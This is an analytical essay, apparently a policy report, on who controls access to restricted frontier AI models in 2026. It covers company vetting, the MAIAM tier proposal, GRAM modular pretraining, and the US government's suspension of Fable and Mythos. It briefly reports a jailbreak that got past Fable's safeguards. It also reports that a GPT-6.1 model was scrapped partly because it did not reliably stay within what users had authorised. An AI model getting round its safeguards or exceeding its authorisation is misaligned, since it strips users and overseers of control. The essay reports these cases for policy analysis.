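OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the check passes 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. The developer would turn away 90 malicious applicants and 495 honest ones, and would still admit 10 malicious ones. A stricter check would stop some of those 10, but it would probably also turn away many more honest applicants.

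Developers therefore also monitor people after admitting them. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data by default, and limits how long their access keys last. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts, which protect against stolen logins. A developer can catch an approved user with bad intentions only by noticing suspicious requests.

Most of the 495 would benefit from a second review. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence, and gives people who apply for too high a level any lower level they qualify for. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions appeals over identity checks, for which staff can consult records held by Persona, an outside company. OpenAI has been less accommodating in at least one case. In a thread on its forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing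 Verification despite Persona Success*, someone told a rejected applicant that verification did not support retries or appeals. The applicant had already retried four or five times because the website kept prompting them to.

Both companies can remove a participant without asking anyone else. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The participant terms that OpenAI published in August go further, allowing the company to suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services "or its business". A company that has built its security work around the model could lose access without breaking any rule.

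### Biology

Verification started later in biology. In August, Anthropic explained in *Expanding support for scientists* that its public Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon. Academic biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models. Meanwhile, Anthropic was building the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give approved scientists access to Mythos.

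In early September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised that enrolment would open soon. By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos for biomedical work. Fewer people also needed to apply, because the classifiers had improved. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's safeguards diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after an August update.

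OpenAI relies heavily on the applicant's institution. *Trusted access for biology research* limits participants to work that their institution has authorised and that they described in their application, such as vaccine development or public health. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers the institution's biosafety and security controls. A university that already reviews risky experiments can do some of the checking that an AI company is poorly equipped to do. However, relying on institutions excludes competent biologists who don't belong to one.

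### Narrower access as risk rises: the MAIAM proposal

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose as a general rule for all of these decisions that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise, and that it should also depend on how safe the system has proved to be. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, adds registration and identity checks as capability increases. Tier 3 contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes and with full records.

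A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for each of four things: capability (C), autonomy (A), the domain it works in (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| Case | C | A | D | S | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician checks a proof with a frontier model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
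| A small research model designs viral proteins | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| A swindler writes fake hospital emails with a small teaching model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mathematician's purpose is harmless, but Toh and Jain state that purpose cannot lower the tier that a model's capability requires. Someone who only wants a letter translated loses little by using a Tier 2 model, but the mathematician may need the best model and would have to belong to a vetted organisation to get it. Anthropic handles this case better by giving everyone Fable and blocking dangerous subjects.

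Taking the highest score matters for the viral-protein model because its low general ability would pull down an average and obscure its dangerous specialism. Toh and Jain say only that such a system deserves a higher tier than a general one of equal ability, and do not specify which tier. It would go in Tier 3 if tests found that it gave real help with a pathogen.

The rule misses the swindler because it classifies systems, and here the danger comes from the user. It would also miss someone who downloaded the teaching model and built it into an agent that acts for days without supervision. The agent's high autonomy should move it to Tier 3, but nobody is checking by then. Toh and Jain themselves make a similar point, arguing that regulators learn little about modified copies from a safety test of the published weights.

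The proposal would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and govern access. It concedes that the science of evaluation is young and that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. It also sets no numerical threshold between Tiers 2 and 3, the boundary that applicants would dispute.

### One model with removable knowledge

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so Fable still contains the knowledge its classifiers are meant to guard. Classifiers can fail, and in June Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A developer could instead train a separate model for each class of user and leave the dangerous material out of some, but it would have to pay for another training run for each extra model.

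*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time (half, in the main experiment). The core also learns from ordinary text, and a random module is occasionally switched on during this training so that the core learns to work with or without it. The developer switches off the virology module when serving a user who lacks permission for that subject. One training run with four modules provides 2⁴, or 16, combinations of permissions.

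The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters (weights) and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM closely matched separately trained models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, using a fifth of the training compute. The team then tried to restore the missing subjects with extra training on about half a million tokens of each. GRAM resisted this about as well as models never trained on the material, whereas a method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject mostly failed. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal worked better in larger models.

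GRAM also removed more of a subject than data filtering did when only half the data had labels. The team measured what remained of a removed subject as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. That share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for models trained on filtered data. Much of the 60% reflects general command of language.

Five billion parameters is small by current standards, and Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is a rough guide to what someone could do with the models. Some subjects may also overlap too much with useful ones to be separated from them.

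If the method works at full size, it would help MAIAM's mathematician, because a frontier model without its virology and cybersecurity modules might qualify for a lower tier. It wouldn't help a developer decide who should get the cybersecurity module. Someone defending a bank needs the same knowledge as someone trying to rob it, so someone still has to check who the applicants are.

### Four hard cases

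Volunteer maintainers have a strong claim because so many people depend on their code. Anthropic lists them among the individuals who can apply for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a reported flaw is real and so helps maintainers who receive many reports. But each maintainer needs a paid plan and a passport or similar document, which excludes anyone who wants to stay pseudonymous. Individual approval also covers only one person, so a project with ten maintainers and no legal entity needs ten applications. OpenAI takes a different approach with Patch the Planet, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes as a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix open-source flaws. Maintainers don't have to apply for access themselves, but they still have to review the fixes.

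Offensive security researchers have trouble because their ordinary work looks like crime. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval can help. AppSec Santa (2026) sent Claude the same request about a computer worm before and after joining Anthropic's programme, and only the first was blocked. But Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their safeguards may still block some legitimate work even after approval.

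A freelancer who writes exploits has no such route at either company, because the levels that cover this work admit only organisations. Registering a company might get round the rule at Anthropic, since one recent CVE credit in the firm's name would meet the evidence requirement. Registering would not make the freelancer any more trustworthy, so admitting only organisations is a weak test of character. The rule still makes some sense, because a firm has contracts and a reputation to lose.

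A developer can easily identify a foreign government's cyber agency, but it is hard to judge how the agency will use a model. Anthropic publishes evidence requirements for government red teams, and OpenAI's separate terms for governments permit defensive work and forbid offensive operations. Some cyber agencies, however, have close ties to intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. If such an agency uses a model to find a security flaw, it can report the flaw or keep it for espionage, and the developer may see identical requests in both cases.

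In October Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and that it considered the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over access. Both worries are reasonable, but they also apply to American agencies. A foreign agency that wants Specialized Access also has to pass a review involving the US government, so its defences would depend partly on US consent.

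A developer's competitors can get early access, at least if they are important enough. Google was a Glasswing launch partner although it sells rival models. Small security companies are in a weaker position. Anthropic sells its own scanning service, Claude Security, and must approve each product that other firms build on the unlocked models. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can instruct directly. That limit has a good safety reason, but it also protects Anthropic's own product.

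The conflict may become sharper in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans to run its own drug programmes, mainly in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. A biotech firm might still hesitate to describe its research plans to a possible rival to get access. An outside reviewer could check the firm's purpose and give Anthropic only a yes or no.

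### How much should the company decide?

Companies can act quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and it can cut off a suspicious user without waiting for a hearing. Toh and Jain, who favour independent bodies, accept that thresholds set in law are slow and coarse. The developer also knows its users unusually well, because it can see their requests and learn which legitimate ones its safeguards block.

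The argument that a company should control risks it may be liable for is weaker in OpenAI's case, because its terms shift part of the cost to the customers it admits. Customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the rules. Victims might still sue OpenAI, and its reputation would still suffer.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, although it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. One of its examples is the launch of Fable, when Anthropic told users if it sent their questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, but not if it diverted questions because it suspected them of using its answers to train a rival. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made these diversions visible too. Anthropic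 had justified its discretion on safety grounds, but it also served the company's commercial interests, and outsiders couldn't object until they knew about it.

Leaving aside whether a company has any right to choose, the good arguments for discretion support less of it than companies now have. The need for speed justifies letting them suspend an account first and explain later, but it doesn't justify vague admission criteria, which they can write in advance. Companies have good reason to hide the signals they use to detect attackers, who could otherwise avoid them, but Anthropic's list of accepted credentials shows that a company can publish much of the rest.

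## Who decides: the United States government's role in 2026

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves which outsiders could use their restricted models. In June 2026, the US government began to influence those choices, and for 18 days it kept two of Anthropic's models under a direct legal order.

Authority to allocate is the power to make a decision about access that everyone else involved will follow. Officials can influence a company's decision in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the company refuses. A company can ignore advice, or decline or leave a voluntary agreement, without the government punishing it. A company that resists informal pressure breaks no law, but it has reason to expect trouble later, perhaps a lost contract or a hostile investigation. A legal command rests on a statute, and a company that disobeys it risks fines or prosecution.

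A company can challenge a government order in court, but informal pressure is harder to contest because there is no order for a judge to strike down. The same polite request may also be advice to one company and pressure on another, depending on what each has recently seen happen to a competitor.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so participation is voluntary for companies. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also told them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spy agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

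Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order gives two purposes for early access, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing among applicants.

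The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, though news reports have often described them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. If a developer used all 30 days and then kept the model with partners for nine weeks, as long as Anthropic took between Project Glasswing and Fable 5, the public would wait 93 days.

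The best-known clause provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from using the section as a source of licensing power, but they keep the powers that Congress gave them in other laws. A later clause expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. White House officials have cited the best-known clause as a ban on such requirements, which is broader than what it provides.

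The order also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools. These tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". This addresses the complaint that early access goes mainly to large firms. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the expanded services.

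The order creates no right enforceable against the government, according to its last section, so a rural hospital that never gets access can't sue under it. The hospital could still sue under another law if officials had broken one. But whether it gets the promised help depends on CISA's willingness and budget.

### The Fable and Mythos suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*). Within days, news of an Amazon researcher's jailbreak of Fable had reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's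 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If those requests came before the formal letter, officials moved from asking to ordering in three days at most.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays Bloomberg's account of the letter. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

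The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a business would also have had trouble checking nationality, because a sales tool or coding agent can call a model on behalf of foreign staff who never log in to the model themselves.

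Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a congressional hearing. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

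Anthropic disputed the evidence on the evening of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for faults this small, no developer could release anything. It also said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

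Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

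These objections are convincing for this jailbreak, because attackers could get the same thing elsewhere even if Fable were withheld. They are weaker as a defence of Fable in general, because Anthropic conceded in the same statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would give access to the underlying Mythos model. Officials might reasonably have treated this narrow jailbreak as a warning of worse ones. But they published no evidence of anything worse, so outsiders can't tell whether this was their reasoning.

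David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, put some of the blame on Anthropic. He said Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Others suspected that the government held a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Commerce Department could have answered that suspicion by showing that it had tested other companies' models in the same way. Four House members, two from each party, asked for those test results in a letter of 18 June that contained twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

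On 26 June Lutnick let organisations named in an annex to a second letter use Mythos 5 again. According to Bove, the annex named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for another four days, so the government was allowing some organisations to use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the safer one. That makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

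Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, according to Spencer Fane. CAISI tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The suspension ended with a better safeguard, though Anthropic could probably have built the classifier with the model still online.

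The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

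### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers. The department had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

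Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the same act lets the bureau require a licence where an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Either ground applies here only if two new claims hold: that export law controls the model, and that letting a foreigner use it counts as exporting it.

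The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no item for which Fable or Mythos was required. To get round this, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers from the model as the controlled technology. But the department applied the licence requirement to the models themselves, and most chatbot answers have nothing to do with controlled goods.

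The claim that using the model is an export looks even weaker. Giving a foreigner controlled technology in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that using software over the internet is not an export. Members of Congress have proposed a law to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

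The best argument for the department is probably that foreign rivals could copy Fable by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing with its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The comparison is good but inexact, because a rival who distils a model gets a working substitute without recovering the original. Distillation may therefore give away more of what the law is meant to protect.

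The remedy also did not match the danger, because a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in a country like Canada.

Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications. That may be enough under the regulation on military intelligence, but the four House members had asked about the statute on emerging technologies. They read that statute as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology to control. If they are right, the department skipped a required step for one of its two legal grounds for the letter.

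On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. The department has not abandoned its theory, and Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to many other cloud services, particularly security tools. The firm suggests that the bureau could instead list the technical features that concern it under an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know whether the controls applied to it.

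### GPT-5.6 and the 20 partners

While Fable was still offline, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government approved, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. This was the first time that the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

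The preview began the next day with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. No law required OpenAI to follow that feedback, but the company launched only to customers the government had approved.

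OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards a wider launch and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the flagship version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and fell below the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk. In trials on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because of its own concern that people might combine the model with other tools in ways its tests had missed.

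CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the government had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

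Critics did not believe this. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said that the country had had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Their description fits the vetting of customers better than the timing of the launch. OpenAI might have run a two-week limited preview anyway, but it is hard to see why it would have wanted officials to vet its customers one at a time.

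### The August framework

Officials soon gained influence over the customer lists for more than one launch. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again called participation voluntary, and CNBC's sources again disagreed. If the report is right, an organisation could meet all of an AI company's conditions and still fail a federal check whose criteria it could not read.

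The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and discussed it with technology companies three days later, but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. There is a case for keeping a test of hacking ability secret, but little reason to keep an application procedure secret.

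Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it would focus on the leading American developers' best products and exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Open-weight models were cheaper to use and less capable than the best American ones. The exemption is practical because many of them come from China, whose developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA. It also spares smaller American developers a review that few of them need.

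Exempting American developers' open models, though, is hard to defend on security grounds. Officials can ask a company to restrict a hosted model after launch, but not one whose weights are already public, so a review before release matters most for open models. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only six or seven months on cyber tasks. A developer might therefore withhold a closed model for weeks while anyone could download an open one that was nearly as good at hacking. Exempting only open models below the cyber threshold would avoid this, at least for developers within reach of American officials.

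*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" but reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

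A regional water company, for example, may know that the order mentions local utilities and that larger firms already have access to a covered model. Unless the framework specifies where to apply, the company can only lobby officials or ask a developer to nominate it. Both routes favour firms that already have people in Washington or a large contract with the developer.

### Did later models go through the process?

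OpenAI also staged its next big release, but much faster. On 3 September it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason it gave was that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Developers still hold back models on their own judgement, so a delay does not by itself show that the government intervened.

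GPT-6.2 went to paying users on the day it launched, 17 November, with no public waiting period. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both versions of the model "Critical" for cyber risk, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, had been limited to about 20 approved customers for 13 days.

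Safeguards may explain some of this. OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's default limits so much that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The government may also have examined GPT-6.2 before the launch, since the order allows such a review and does not require anyone to announce it. Or officials may have become less worried about each new release.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models went through the federal process. Anthropic promised in June to let the government test its frontier models before release, so it probably did so with Fable 5.2, but the promise is weak evidence of a test. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first, which fits the order's design, but it could have done that without an official request.

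The administration has made a separate agreement with the industry. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each also commits to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. These commitments concern how the companies supervise their models, and the published milestones do not cover who gets access.

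### How voluntary is it?

The table sets out the main steps, their legal basis and what a company risked by refusing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | President's authority over federal agencies | None in the text |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations, on a disputed reading | Criminal charges |
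| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to listed organisations | Exemption from the 12 June requirement | Same charges for serving foreign nationals outside the exemption |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview | No legal order; a request while the order's framework was unfinished | No stated penalty, but possibly a similar letter |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn after Anthropic's commitments | Same export powers, held in reserve | A new licence requirement |
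| August | Framework for reviewing new models | Executive Order 14409 | Not public |
| 30 September | Joint Commitment | None; "morally binding" | Mainly embarrassment |

OpenAI said openly that it did not want officials to keep controlling access to its models in this way, which suggests that it would have handled its June release differently without the government's request. It had also just seen Anthropic lose its two best models on a Friday evening. Still, the case that OpenAI acted freely is stronger than its critics allow. According to Axios' source, the company was already working with the government on the release before Anthropic shut down its models. It also had safety reasons for a phased launch, and the restriction was short.

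Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any developer thinking of ignoring the order's pathway now knew it. The scheme is voluntary in law, but in practice it puts informal pressure on the leading American developers, backed by the possibility of compulsion.

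The strength of the pressure depends on export powers that look legally doubtful. A developer that refused an order and sued might well win, but it would probably lose weeks of sales first, and managers who ignored the order while waiting for a judge would risk prosecution. Anthropic thought its order unjustified but obeyed it the same evening. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

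A hosted model reaches millions of people at once, and writing a regulation takes months, so a government that believes it has found a serious danger needs a way to act the same day. That justifies a short suspension while experts check the evidence, but it does not explain why officials approved OpenAI's customers individually. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and officials could have asked it to postpone the launch.

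## What rationing costs

When officials approved OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers one by one, the vetting took up staff time on both sides while everyone else waited 13 days. Institutional cost is the time, money and delay that an allocation regime imposes on everyone involved. Applicants write proposals and gather documents, and reviewers read them. The allocator pays for administration, such as staff, websites and identity checks. Delay keeps people from doing what they would have done with the compute or the model. Some applicants also spend money to win favour, for instance by hiring a lobbyist. The best measurements of institutional cost come from research grants and telescope time, where experts also choose among written proposals and refuse most of them.

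### Where the hours go

*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four British funding schemes. The average application cost £24,445 in people's time, about 3% of the sum requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so the time spent on all applications cost about 13p for each pound awarded. Applicants bore 89% of this cost, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. These figures exclude the funder's own administration, which costs around 3% of its budget.

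The survey's response rate was only 11%, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, earlier British and Australian studies arrived at 13% and 14% using other methods. Not all of the time is wasted, since 80% of applicants said that writing the proposal had improved their thinking.

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists in the United States. A proposal took its lead author 116 hours on average and the other investigators 55. The hours spent were unrelated to whether the proposal succeeded and almost unrelated to the amount requested. *Impact of Declining Proposal Success Rates on Scientific Productivity* (2015) converts these hours into lost papers. Writing one astronomy proposal to the National Science Foundation takes time that would otherwise produce about 0.41 papers. At a 20% success rate,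 astronomers therefore lose about two papers for each award, while a grant produces about eight. If fewer than about 6% of proposals succeeded, astronomers would lose more papers by applying than the grants would yield.

If applying for a small award takes as much work as applying for a large one, elaborate applications are hardest to justify for small awards. At $50 an hour, 171 hours of work costs $8,550, which would be far too much to spend applying for $10,000 of computing time. The survey covered much larger grants, so applicants for small awards may well work less. But the calculation supports ACCESS's practice of asking newcomers for only a short summary.

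Supercomputer operators describe a similar burden. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organisations that run or oversee research computing. Operators said an allocation review takes 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, a service for physicists and cosmologists, assesses about 67 applications a round, judges the science and the computing case separately, and takes months to finish. These are estimates from interviews, not timed records. *FAIR-Compute* also reports that most centres charge users for the processors they reserve, whether or not they use them productively, so users ask for more time than they need and some of the machine sits idle.

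### Why competition eats into the prize

The economist Gordon Tullock studied rent-seeking, in which people spend resources on capturing a prize instead of producing anything. In his standard model, n contenders compete for one prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A contender who spends x while the others together spend X expects to gain Vx/(x + X) − x. If all the contenders are alike, each does best by spending V(n − 1)/n², so their total spending is

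V(n − 1)/n.

Two contenders for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten spend 9 each, or 90 in total. This fairly describes lobbying for a place on a list of trusted partners, because lobbying reveals little about who would use the model best.

A written proposal reveals something about the quality of an idea, since a good idea is easier to present convincingly than a bad one. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modeled grant competitions on this assumption. Each researcher has a project of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing takes time away from research, and the researcher recovers part of that loss (a third, in their example) by sharpening the idea, but the rest is wasted.

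If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, everyone whose project is worth more than some threshold v* writes an equally strong proposal and wins, and everyone else stays out. The winner with the least valuable project wastes effort worth as much as the project itself. Under Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative assumptions about the effort proposals take, a winner whose project is worth v wastes v*²/v. Project values in their example run from 0.25 to 1, with low values the most common. The table shows the results for several rules.

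| Rule | Average value of a funded project | Average waste per award | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
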